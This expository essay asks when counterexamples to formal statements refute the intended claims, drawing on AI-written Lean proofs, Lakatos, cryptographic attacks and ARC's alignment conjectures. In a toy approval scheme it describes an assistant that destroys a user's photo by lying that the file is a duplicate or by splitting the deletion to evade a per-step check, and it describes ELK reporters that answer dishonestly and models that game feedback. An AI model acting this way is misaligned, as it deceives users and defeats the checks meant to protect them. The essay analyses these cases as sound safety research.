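The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, as Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions in three dimensions can blow up, which resolves one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Scientific American explains that in a blow-up, the equations make the fluid's speed infinite at some points. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof.

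Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that the Lean proof does not follow the written one, so Lean's acceptance of it is little evidence that the written argument is right. To illustrate the problem, they gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0 when it should be 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted.

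They found two mismatches of this general kind in OpenAI's work, though they do not say the written proof is wrong in either place. One is in a lemma about solving the equation Nφ = F, where N is differentiation in a fixed direction. The written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

The extra derivative arises because the two proofs sum over the frequencies k that make up F differently. Each further bounded derivative of F makes the contribution of high frequencies fall off one power faster, and undoing N makes it fall off one power slower. With four extra derivatives, the written proof sums (1 + |k|)⁻³ over a two-dimensional grid, which is finite because the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4, so it needs one more derivative. Its bound is weaker, but either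 bound can be used because F in this lemma has derivatives of every order.

The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of a particular problem must have the same velocity. The written proof bounds a pressure term using only a local measure of the difference between the velocities. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, and its proof is substantially different. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

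They attribute such mismatches to the way AI systems write Lean proofs. The system starts with a fixed statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Lean doesn't check whether the final version uses the original reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation would never pass, so the system has to find another argument.

These mismatches are in steps leading to the final theorem, not in the theorem itself, so they don't make the blow-up result a disproof of the wrong statement. If the final Lean statement is faithful, the Lean proof still establishes the intended theorem by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, which seems right. For example, a mathematician who wanted to reuse the lemma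 with four extra derivatives could not cite the Lean theorem as support.

They also describe a case where the statements themselves were wrong. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 checked declarations. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy wrote in the Lean community's forum that he could not find one of those formalized statements without a fatal error. If he is right, Lean's checks are very little evidence that the book was formalized, since they cover theorems the textbook doesn't contain.

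### How hard is it to resolve an ambiguity?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about ambiguity, which they summarize as showing that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". The theorem is sound, but the summary is easy to overinterpret.

In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, an author lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients in a variable n and k other variables. For some number e, the author defines N as the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial if N exists, but otherwise r is undefined and, in their view, a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark.

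They prove that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether N exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. By adding more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N, they get increasingly hard families of questions, with no upper limit. So no program can return either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every question in these families.

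But the theorem is about whole families of statements, and an individual statement may be easy. In the worked Lean example, the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. Setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solves the equation, so N does not exist. Lean accepts a translation anyway, because Mathlib sets the least element of an empty set to 0 by default. A careful reader could catch that mistake quickly.

The theorem also depends on requiring the translator to decide whether N exists. A translator could instead include the assumption in the statement, as in "there is a least such n, and the identity holds for the resulting r". This is a reasonable reading of what the author asserted, and the translator can write it without knowing whether it is true. The theorem also allows a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". It gives human translators no advantage, since they have no general method for such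 questions either.

It has even less to do with problem 75. Erdős had left a condition out of that problem, and no computation on the sentence he published would have recovered it. People found the condition by asking experts and reading his other papers.

### When a counterexample is only an example

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August also included the first construction of a non-sofic group. Roughly, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. OpenAI's manuscript presents the result as a counterexample to the "soficity conjecture" that every group is sofic. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) thinks it more natural to call the group an example. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reported this as an argument that one of the famous results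 "is not really a counterexample". That wording could easily suggest that OpenAI had refuted the wrong statement.

Gowers suggests that mathematicians call something a counterexample when it disproves a claim they had good reason to believe. He doubts that many experts strongly believed that every group is sofic, and the literature already contained several proposals for constructing a non-sofic group. He takes a similar view of OpenAI's new lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers. People who had expected the opposite could call it a counterexample, but Gowers was neutral and had worked on the problem years earlier in what turned out to be the right direction.

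His distinction is about what people expected, and he acknowledges that any such example logically contradicts a universal statement. If a non-sofic group exists, "every group is sofic" is false, however few people believed it. But the distinction does affect how much people learn from the result, because refuting a claim that nobody was confident in changes fewer minds than refuting one that other work relied on.

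Gowers's post contains a gap between wording and intention. He writes that, by Vinogradov's theorem, every sufficiently large positive integer is a sum of three primes, but Vinogradov proved this for odd integers. If an even number is a sum of three primes, one of them must be 2, so the post's wording would imply that every sufficiently large even number is a sum of two primes, which is a form of Goldbach's conjecture. Elsewhere in the post, Gowers treats Goldbach's conjecture as unproved, which is good evidence that he accidentally left out the word "odd".

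## Conditions under which a counterexample refutes the scheme

A refutation of a formal statement carries over to the intended claim if the claim implies the statement. For the extreme value theorem a reader can check that directly. The authors of an alignment scheme have usually written only prose, though, and people can disagree about what the prose implies. A critic then has to argue from the formal failure to a failure of the scheme, and the argument needs four premises:

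1. The witness meets the hypotheses of the formal statement and breaks its conclusion.
2. The authors meant their claim to cover cases like the witness.
3. What goes wrong in the witness is something they meant the scheme to prevent.
4. The fault lies in the scheme and not in somebody's description of it.

A proof checker can confirm only the first premise. Five questions help with the others:

- Does the witness meet the authors' assumptions, stated and unstated?
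- Is the outcome a harm that the authors meant to prevent?
- Does the witness, or a close variant of it, survive the smallest honest repair?
- Does it recur under other reasonable formalizations?
- Will people build the formal text itself, so that a loophole in the text becomes a loophole in the product?

If the first two answers are clearly yes, the intended claim is false. Authors and critics often dispute those answers, in which case the answers to the questions about repairs and other formalizations provide evidence. A fault that disappears when someone corrects a definition was probably in the definition. The question about building the formal text matters because, if the text is the program that will run, a mistake in it does damage whatever its authors intended.

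Some repairs change only the description of a scheme, as when someone adds "positive" to the misstated Fermat theorem, while others change what engineers have to build. If removing a counterexample requires changing the design, the original design was faulty, even if the change is tiny.

### Three witnesses against the approval scheme

The toy scheme requires approval for irreversible actions, and its formal version applies that rule to each step separately. Suppose developers enforce the rule with a check that blocks any irreversible step lacking approval, and make this claim:

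> in every run that passes the check, the user permanently loses nothing without having knowingly agreed to lose it

A counterexample is a run that passes the check but still causes the user a loss. Each of the three below destroys the only copy of a photograph.

- *Blank field.* The formal code counts an action as approved unless the approval field contains the word "no". The assistant deletes the photograph while the field is blank. The software that users actually have treats a blank field as a refusal.
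- *Split deletion.* The assistant overwrites the photograph in 100 steps, a hundredth at a time. The computer's undo command restores only the latest change. The code counts a step as reversible if one further command would put the file back as it was before the step, so no step needs approval. After the last step, the undo command recovers only the last hundredth.
- *False description.* The assistant tells the user that the photograph is a duplicate, and the user approves its deletion.

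| | Blank field | Split deletion | False description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the authors' assumptions? | No | Disputed | Yes, unless they assumed an honest assistant |
| A harm they meant to prevent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survives the smallest honest repair? | No | Depends on the repair | Yes |
| Recurs under other formalizations? | Unlikely | Under some | Under most |
| Harmful only if the formal code is what runs? | Yes | No | No |

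The blank field is a statement-only counterexample. The authors would reject the definition as soon as they read it carefully, and requiring the word "yes" fixes it. Another programmer working from the same prose would probably not repeat the mistake. But if the company ships the formal code as its permission check, the assistant can delete a photograph without anyone's consent.

The false description refutes the scheme. The authors specified *informed* approval in their prose, so they already considered uninformed approval a danger. Adding "informed" to the definition doesn't let the software tell what the user understands, and the user's information comes from the assistant. Requiring a true description would not help much, because the assistant could truthfully say that it was removing a large file nobody had opened for a year. The authors might reply that they had assumed an honest assistant.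 They can assume that, but the scheme then protects people only from an assistant's honest mistakes.

The split deletion is the hard case because the verdict depends on what "reversible" means, which the prose does not specify. If the user could still undo every step at the end, they could undo all 100 in reverse order and recover the photograph. They can't, because each new step discards the means of undoing the previous one. Under a stricter definition, a step would be reversible only if everything recoverable before it is still recoverable afterward. Step 2 would then be irreversible, since it makes the first hundredth of the photograph unrecoverable, and the check would stop the assistant there.

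On a computer that can undo only the last change, the stricter definition makes almost every edit irreversible. An assistant helping with an essay would need approval for nearly every sentence, and the user would soon approve requests without reading them. The check could instead apply to the combined effect of a series of steps, but then someone has to decide which steps form a series. An assistant that spread the 100 steps over a month, among thousands of unrelated edits, might still pass the check.

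The authors can reasonably argue that destroying a photograph is an irreversible action in ordinary English, however many steps it takes, and that whoever formalized the rule got "action" wrong. It is also reasonable for a critic to reply that a working check must be applied to each step before it happens, and that the authors never explained how to do this. Choosing between these arguments requires looking at the repair the authors offer.

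### Honest repair and evasion

Mathematicians had a long dispute of this kind over Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) retold the dispute in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. According to Euler's formula, a polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

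The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the surface is made of rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. With one face gone, V − E + F should be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Next, the teacher removes the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

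A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the flat network takes away a face but no edge or corner. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof without refuting the formula. A global counterexample refutes the formula itself. A flaw in the safety proof for an alignment scheme may likewise be a flaw only in the argument, not in the scheme.

Another pupil then offers a global counterexample, a solid cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. The two surfaces together give 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A pupil called Delta rejects this. He says that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and that a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, so the example is two polyhedra. The others produce two pyramids joined at a single corner, which give 3, and he adds conditions to exclude those. When they produce a picture frame, which gives 0, he adds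 a condition about how planes cut through the solid. The class calls this method monster-barring.

The pupil Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Nobody could then refute the formula, but it would no longer be a claim about solids. Lakatos shows in his footnotes that real mathematicians came close to this. In 1852 Ludwig Schläfli said that a star-shaped solid was not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula. The monsters were not always artificial, either. Simon Lhuilier got the idea of the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals inside them.

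Excluding a counterexample is sometimes legitimate. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (Baskent 2012) describes the monsters as objects that people did not have in mind when they proposed the conjecture, and sometimes that is true. Erdős intended the condition missing from problem 75, as his earlier paper proves. Delta has no such evidence, and he claims to have always meant each new condition just after someone shows him that he needs it.

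A second method, exception-barring, accepts the counterexample and restricts the claim. One version lists the known exceptions, as in "the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels, and so on." The teacher objects that nobody can know when the list is complete. The other version limits the claim to a safe class, such as polyhedra without dents or holes, and may exclude many cases where the formula was true.

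The teacher prefers lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and making that step a condition of the theorem. A picture frame can't be stretched flat after one face is cut out, so the theorem should cover only polyhedra that can. A small cube sitting on a larger one meets this condition but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The top of the larger cube is now a ring-shaped face, and a diagonal drawn across the ring need not cut it in two, which breaks the second step. The teacher therefore adds the condition that any diagonal divides its face.

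Defenders of the approval scheme could use any of the three methods to respond to the split deletion. They could say that a destructive series of edits isn't a series of "edits" in their sense, which is monster-barring. They could forbid changing a photograph in more than 50 steps, but a critic would then offer a counterexample that uses 49 steps, or one that uses a diary instead of a photograph. Or they could restrict the scheme to assistants that only read files, where it would be safe but of little use.

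Lemma-incorporation does better. The argument that the check protects the user relied on an unstated lemma: if each unapproved step can be undone, then all of them together can be. The photograph shows that this lemma fails when the computer doesn't keep a record of old changes. The authors should add a condition: the computer keeps every earlier version of a file until the user knowingly agrees to discard it. Engineers can build and test for this condition without knowing in advance whether the scheme works, which nobody could do with Alpha's definition of a polyhedron. The condition requires more storage, but it doesn't overwhelm the user with requests.

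The split deletion refutes the scheme for computers with a limited undo command, because the repair changes what engineers must build. If the authors designed the scheme for a system that keeps complete histories, and the person who formalized it left that out, the split deletion refutes only the formal statement. A note in the original design documents would show which system the authors had in mind.

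Lemma-incorporation can also become evasion. A plain cylinder has three faces, two edges and no corners, so it gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. The cylinder technically satisfies the condition about diagonals because it has none. Alpha, who had mocked Delta's shifting definitions, now insists that everyone had understood the condition to require at least one diagonal. Another pupil ends up with the same theorem but admits that this requirement is new and that the old theorem was false.

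### Criteria from the philosophy of logic

Philosophers have also proposed general criteria for when a formula adequately represents a sentence. Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda propose a criterion of reliability, which Reinmuth (2020) quotes. Under this criterion, a formula is inadequate if it is a premise or the conclusion of any formally valid argument that people would find incorrect when translated back into clear ordinary language. A companion principle, ambitiousness, favours formulas that capture more of the arguments people do find correct.

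In the blank-field case, the faulty definition fails the reliability test because it lets one formally derive "the deletion was approved" from "nobody answered the request", an inference no English speaker would accept. In the false-description case, the formalization isn't ambitious enough. "The user gave informed approval for the deletion" implies that the user knew what would be lost, but one can't derive this from a formula that records only a "yes".

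Baumgartner and Lampert (2008), in *Adequate formalization*, raise two objections to an earlier criterion of the same type. First, every formula has infinitely many consequences, which nobody can finish checking, so a formula can fail the test but never conclusively pass it. Second, testing one inference requires already having adequate formulas for the other sentences in it.

These objections have less force once somebody has a counterexample, because the critic then has only one inference to check. The formal statement implies that a run like the one in the counterexample cannot happen, and the critic has to ask whether the scheme, as its authors understood it, implies this too. If it doesn't, the formal statement was unreliable on the point the counterexample depends on.

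Baumgartner and Lampert want a formula to be true and false in the same circumstances as the sentence it formalizes, under every interpretation that logic allows. Writing their example "Cameron is a mother or Cameron is a woman" as "p or q" allows p to be true and q false, which would make Cameron a mother but not a woman. They rule this out by analysing "mother" as "woman who has a child". The same problem can produce spurious counterexamples to the approval scheme. If a formalization treats "the user approved the request" and "the user received the request" as unrelated, a search program may report a run in which the user approves a request that never arrived.

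Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, reply that this kind of semantic analysis creates more problems than it solves. They prefer to test a formula by the inferences it supports, and they describe the search for a good formula as a search for reflective equilibrium. People adjust their formulas to fit their judgments about particular arguments, and sometimes their judgments to fit the formulas, until the two agree.

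Georg Brun points out an asymmetry that supports asking about other reasonable formalizations. One adequate formalization is enough to show that an argument is valid, but every valid argument also has invalid formalizations. In his example, the premises are that if every tiger has stripes, then no tiger lacks them, and that no tiger lacks stripes. The conclusion is that every tiger has stripes. A formula that mentions tigers and stripes shows that the argument is valid. If a single letter replaces each whole sentence, the argument becomes "if p then q; q; hence p", a textbook fallacy. A counterexample to that pattern shows only that the formalization omitted structure that makes the argument valid. A critic of a scheme should therefore try the counterexample against a more detailed formalization before concluding that the scheme fails.

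All of these criteria rest on informal judgments about which inferences are correct, so they can't replace those judgments. Baumgartner and Lampert accept this, and think formalization makes the structure of informal reasoning visible but cannot prove that the reasoning is good or bad. This is a practical difficulty for alignment schemes because a scheme's authors are best placed to judge what it implies, but they also want it to survive. In a search for reflective equilibrium, they could revise whichever judgment was inconvenient. One safeguard would be for them to write down, before anyone formalizes the scheme, runs that it should allow and runs that it should rule out.

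Even honest authors may be unable to say whether they meant their scheme to cover a given case. Peregrin and Svoboda (2023), in *Establishing Logical Forms*, deny that logical forms are hidden structures underlying people's thoughts. Those who wrote the approval scheme may never have had a meaning of "irreversible action" definite enough to settle whether it covers 100 small edits. If so, a deletion split into those edits would give them a reason to choose a meaning, but would not yet refute the scheme.

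### The Needham–Schroeder protocol and the dishonest user

Cryptographers have argued over counterexamples to formal security claims for decades. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two people on a computer network can each confirm who the other is. It uses public-key encryption: anybody can encrypt a message for Bob, but only Bob can read it. It also uses nonces, random numbers made up for a single session. Leaving out the messages that fetch the keys, the protocol has three steps:

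1. Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce Nₐ, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Nₐ and a nonce of his own, N_b, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns N_b, encrypted for Bob.

Alice concludes that she has reached Bob because only Bob could have read Nₐ, and Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice because only Alice could have read N_b. A teaching note, *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack*, gives the intended properties as authentication (Alice sent the last message Bob receives) and confidentiality (only the two of them know N_b).

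Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how an intruder can break both. The intruder, Ivan, is an ordinary user of the network, and the attack begins when Alice chooses to open a session with him.

1. Alice sends Ivan her name and Nₐ, encrypted for Ivan.
2. Ivan decrypts them, encrypts them for Bob and sends them on, posing as Alice.
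3. Bob replies with Nₐ and N_b, encrypted for Alice. Ivan can't read this, so he forwards it to her unchanged.
4. Alice finds Nₐ in it and takes it for Ivan's reply. She sends N_b back, encrypted for Ivan.
5. Ivan decrypts N_b and sends it to Bob, encrypted for Bob.

Bob now believes that Alice has opened a session with him. Lowe notes that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can ask it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Ivan's and include both nonces as proof that the request is from Alice.

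Although Alice chose to contact Ivan, she and Bob both follow the protocol correctly, and Bob has never dealt with Ivan. A network with many users will have some dishonest ones, so a protocol that is safe only when every user is honest leaves out much of what people want authentication for. Excluding Ivan on the grounds that the protocol was meant only to protect honest users from outsiders would be monster-barring, unless Needham and Schroeder had clearly announced that restriction.

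The attack doesn't depend on any particular formalization either, because anyone on the network could carry it out. Lowe's model includes the idealization that nobody can break the encryption or guess a nonce, but this limits only the attacker, so an attack that works against perfect encryption also works against real encryption.

Lowe's attack refuted the protocol as published but left its general approach intact. The repair only requires Bob to add his own name to the message in step 2. When Ivan forwards that message, Alice finds Bob's name where she expected Ivan's, and stops. The original protocol was still unsound, despite the small repair, since everyone using it had to change their software.

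In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was secure. He reports in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* that he used FDR, a program that checks models of communicating systems, to discover the attack and to check that a small system running the repaired protocol is secure. He then proved that if the small system is secure, so is a system of any size. Without that proof, the check could have missed an attack that needs more users than the small system has.

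### Random oracles and Fiat–Shamir proofs

A more disputed case began with a counterexample that everyone agreed was contrived. It concerns hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string that looks random. Many cryptographic designs use a hash function, and proving them secure is difficult. Designers therefore often prove security for an idealized system that uses a random oracle instead. The oracle is a function picked at random from all possible functions, and anyone can query it but can't predict its outputs. The designers then replace the oracle with a real hash function and hope that the system stays secure.

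Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, proved that a scheme that is secure with a random oracle may not be secure when a hash function replaces the oracle. In their first, simple case, the designers have already chosen a hash function f. Someone then writes a program that receives a message m, queries the oracle on m, and reveals its secret key if the answer equals f(m). With a random oracle, the two values almost never match; for 256-bit answers, the chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ per attempt. When f replaces the oracle, they always match, so the program reveals its key to anyone who sends it a message.

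The designers could avoid this by picking the hash function at random from a large family after the program is finished. To defeat that defence, Canetti and colleagues have the program treat the message as the description of a hash function, apply that function to the message itself, and reveal its key if the result matches the oracle's answer. Against a true random oracle, an attacker has almost no chance of finding a message that works. In a real system, the description of the hash function is public, so the attacker sends that. Some functions would take the program too long to run, so in the full construction the attacker also sends a short proof of the result that the program can check quickly.

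In this way they built encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every hash function. They call these schemes "unnatural" and do not suggest that any published scheme has the same flaw. But the technique can turn practically any secure design into one that is just as secure with a random oracle but has no secure implementation.

Whether this counterexample refutes a claim depends on the claim's scope. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who set out the method explicitly, had warned that a proof with a random oracle does not guarantee a secure implementation, so the result does not contradict them. It does refute a belief that Canetti and colleagues say was widespread, that such a proof rules out structural flaws and leaves an attacker only the weaknesses of the particular hash function. That belief was about all designs, so one contrived design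 refutes it. The result does not refute the narrower claim that a particular published signature scheme is secure.

The three researchers disagreed about the lesson and published separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction for analysing security. Goldreich thought it useful for rejecting bad designs, but he wanted researchers to stop publishing security proofs that rely on it for now, because readers inferred too much from them. Halevi still preferred standards to use schemes with such proofs over schemes without them.

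Restricting the method to natural designs is an obvious repair, but nobody has defined "natural", so this is exception-barring without a list of exceptions. Halevi explained that a definition is hard to find because it would have to admit an ordinary design and exclude a slightly altered version that is equally secure with a random oracle. He also considered that some designs in use might already be insecure, with attacks nobody had found yet, and thought this would become less likely with each year that no attack was found.

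In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published attacks on a proof system that nobody had designed to fail. In a blog post explaining the background, *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green says that ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. The proof system lets someone prove that a program produced a certain output without the verifier having to rerun it. In its interactive form, the prover commits to a claim about the computation, and then the verifier tests the claim at a random point. The claim concerns polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. A random point from a large enough range therefore almost always exposes a false claim.

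The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction between prover and verifier by computing the test point as a hash of what the prover has sent so far. This is safe with a random oracle, because the prover can't know the point before committing. Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that contains the hash function and computes the test point for its own proof. Roughly speaking, the program then arranges its results so that the true and false claims agree at that point. The verifier therefore accepts a proof of a false statement, and the attack can be adapted to any hash function. They also showed that for any program, someone can write another that behaves identically and comes with an accepted proof of a false output.

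Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds this exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. He says researchers have known since 1986 of odd cases where Fiat–Shamir fails, and that the new ones are slightly less weird but still highly contrived. He is right that the programs are contrived, but the proof system is a standard one, unlike the schemes from 1998. How much the contrivance matters depends on who chooses the program. An attacker can submit a contrived program if the system accepts programs from strangers, but has to get a doctored version past reviewers if a company only proves statements about its own carefully reviewed program.

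The 1998 counterexample therefore had a close variant in a standard system, but nobody published that variant for 27 years. During that time, a critic who asked whether any natural design failed in the same way would have been told that none was known. That was a reason to keep using the method, as Halevi did, but weak evidence that none existed.

Lemma-incorporation suggests a better repair than the word "natural". The attack needs a program that can compute the hash function, so the proof system could accept only programs too simple to do that. Canetti and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their own negative results, which all used a test more complex than the hash function it defeated. They report Kobbi Nissim's result that, for a single test fixed in advance and inputs of limited length, a suitable family of hash functions does resist attack. But Nissim also found a test involving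 several inputs and outputs at once that defeats every family, including families of functions more complex than the test. Restricting the programs would stop the published attack, but a proof system that computes many test points would still need a separate argument that no variant succeeds.

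## Loopholes in conjectures from the Alignment Research Center

A formal statement can also fail its purpose by being true for a reason its authors don't care about. Searching for counterexamples won't expose this fault, because a true statement has none. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety, had this problem several times while trying to state exactly what it believes about neural networks. It published its failed attempts along with the later versions, so outsiders can see what each repair changed.

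### Builders and breakers

ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, describes how ARC tries to break its own proposals. *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits the problem to straightforward questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. In the standard example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model called the predictor forecasts what they will show. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the predictor may know that the diamond will be gone even though the forecast video shows the diamond in place. Researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to say that the diamond will be gone.

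The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to construct a case where it works poorly. The center's *ELK prize results* contains a typical exchange. A direct translator is a reporter that reports what the predictor knows, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. When the video misleadingly shows the diamond in place, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is there. The translator's answers therefore vary more, so the builder suggests rewarding reporters for variable answers. The breaker replies that a simulator could give varied but dishonest answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then answering as if that situation were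 real.

The counterexample counts even if nobody has trained such a reporter, because ARC wanted a strategy that works in the worst case. The breaker may therefore use any case, however improbable. *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such cases may never come up in practice.

### How plausible must a counterexample be?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski sees the game as cooperative. In his *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a good counterexample defeats the central idea of a proposal and rules out as many similar proposals as possible. His example is a model that understands how people give it feedback and has good feedback as its goal. It would behave well in training but might later manipulate the people or the equipment. This counterexample applies to every scheme that teaches only through feedback, because the feedback is consistent with both the behaviour people wanted and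 the pursuit of good feedback.

By this standard, a breaker who sees a way to defeat the whole plan should use it, so a small technical objection suggests that the plan is plausible enough to deserve a more exact statement.

Demski doesn't require worst-case reasoning. If the builder claims only that a plan will probably work, the breaker's counterexample has to be plausible. Suppose the plan needs at least one coin to land heads. With ten coins, the chance that all land tails is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high for a safety plan, but with a billion coins the chance is negligible. He adds that an improbable counterexample may be one of many similar ones that together are too probable to dismiss.

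Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, objected that people who play this game keep assuming that speculative dangers are real, until they are searching only a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was rewarding a pretrained network for approaching a diamond. A breaker says the network might learn to pursue the reward signal instead, and people conclude that simple reinforcement learning can't work. Turner thought they should run experiments to find out which training conditions would make the breaker right. He conjectured that the network would become motivated by diamonds early in training, before it had any detailed model of its own training.

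Demski answered that the builder is free to make that argument or to run the experiment. But he thought AI safety called for unusual rigour, because humanity may get only one attempt, and he doubted that researchers could learn much about far more capable networks by testing today's. Turner then accepted that his complaint was about how he remembered people playing the game, not its ideal form.

Much of the dispute depends on what people are deciding. They should have to rule out the breaker's case before deploying a scheme, but not before spending a year studying it, since the study may show whether the case is realistic. Turner drew nearly the same distinction, saying that people should go by their current probabilities if they had to choose a scheme tomorrow, but not if they still have time to learn more.

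Demski's main example has since become less speculative. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the center's executive director, writes that recent evidence has made it look more likely that penalizing bad behaviour will produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. That supports taking this counterexample seriously, but it doesn't vindicate every speculative counterexample or test Turner's narrower conjecture about early training.

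### The no-coincidence conjecture

More recent work at ARC depends on a belief that surprising facts about neural networks have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers stated the general principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, Gowers would look for an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

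The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to make this exact for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. In the first version, each circuit has n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence is that it outputs 1 on every input. The conjecture was that there is a verifier, a reasonably fast program that reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

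- for every circuit that always outputs 1, some reasonably short advice makes the verifier accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept

"Reasonably" means that the time and length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice was supposed to point out the structure that makes the circuit always output 1. But a verifier can ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few inputs, and accept if it gets 1 every time. It accepts every circuit that always outputs 1. If random circuits behave like random functions, seven inputs are enough to keep the chance of accepting a random circuit below 1%, because the chance of getting seven 1s is 1 in 128. The statement is then true, even though the verifier doesn't identify why a circuit always outputs 1.

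The same version could also be false for another reason. Some natural ways of generating random circuits, such as stacking many layers of gates, mostly produce circuits that give the same output on every input. If more than 1% of random circuits always output 1, the verifier has to accept all of them, so it can't reject 99% of random circuits. Such a refutation would be statement-only, because always outputting 1 would no longer be a surprising coincidence, and the failure would have no bearing on whether surprising coincidences have explanations.

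ARC next tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and defined the coincidence as the output never being all zeros. Sampling no longer works for these circuits. When n is 50, a random function outputs all zeros on about one input in 10¹⁵, so a verifier that tried a million inputs would almost never find one and would accept nearly every circuit. But random circuits of this kind still didn't behave like random functions.

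The published version therefore uses reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. Such a circuit rearranges the strings of 3n bits, so it can't map them all to the same output. The coincidence, called P in the post, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The two requirements on the verifier stay the same.

For n = 5, a circuit has 15 bits, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of its inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement, each of these has a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that ends in five zeros, so one would expect about 32 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly

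> (1 − 1/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ e⁻³²

or about 1 in 80 trillion. For general n, the chance is about e^(−2ⁿ).

That is tiny for one circuit, but there are many circuits. ARC's Jacob Hilton explains in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle* that if it takes ten bits to specify a possibility, and each possibility has a 1% chance of happening, then about ten examples among the 1,024 possibilities should be no surprise. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too rare to expect even one example by luck. P is not that rare at n = 5. ARC's suggested random circuit has n² layers of n gates, with 40,320 choices for each gate, which gives more than 10⁵⁷⁵ circuits with 15 bits, so a great many of them should have the property by luck. At n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, even counting all the ways to wire them, and each has a chance of about 10^(−455,000), so luck should produce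 no examples.

Some large circuits do have the property, but for a reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. ARC also reports that the small circuits it examined that had the property had obvious structure. Luck matters less in circuits with few layers, where a single bit can much more easily pass through every gate and come out flipped. ARC acknowledges that these experiments don't settle the question for large circuits.

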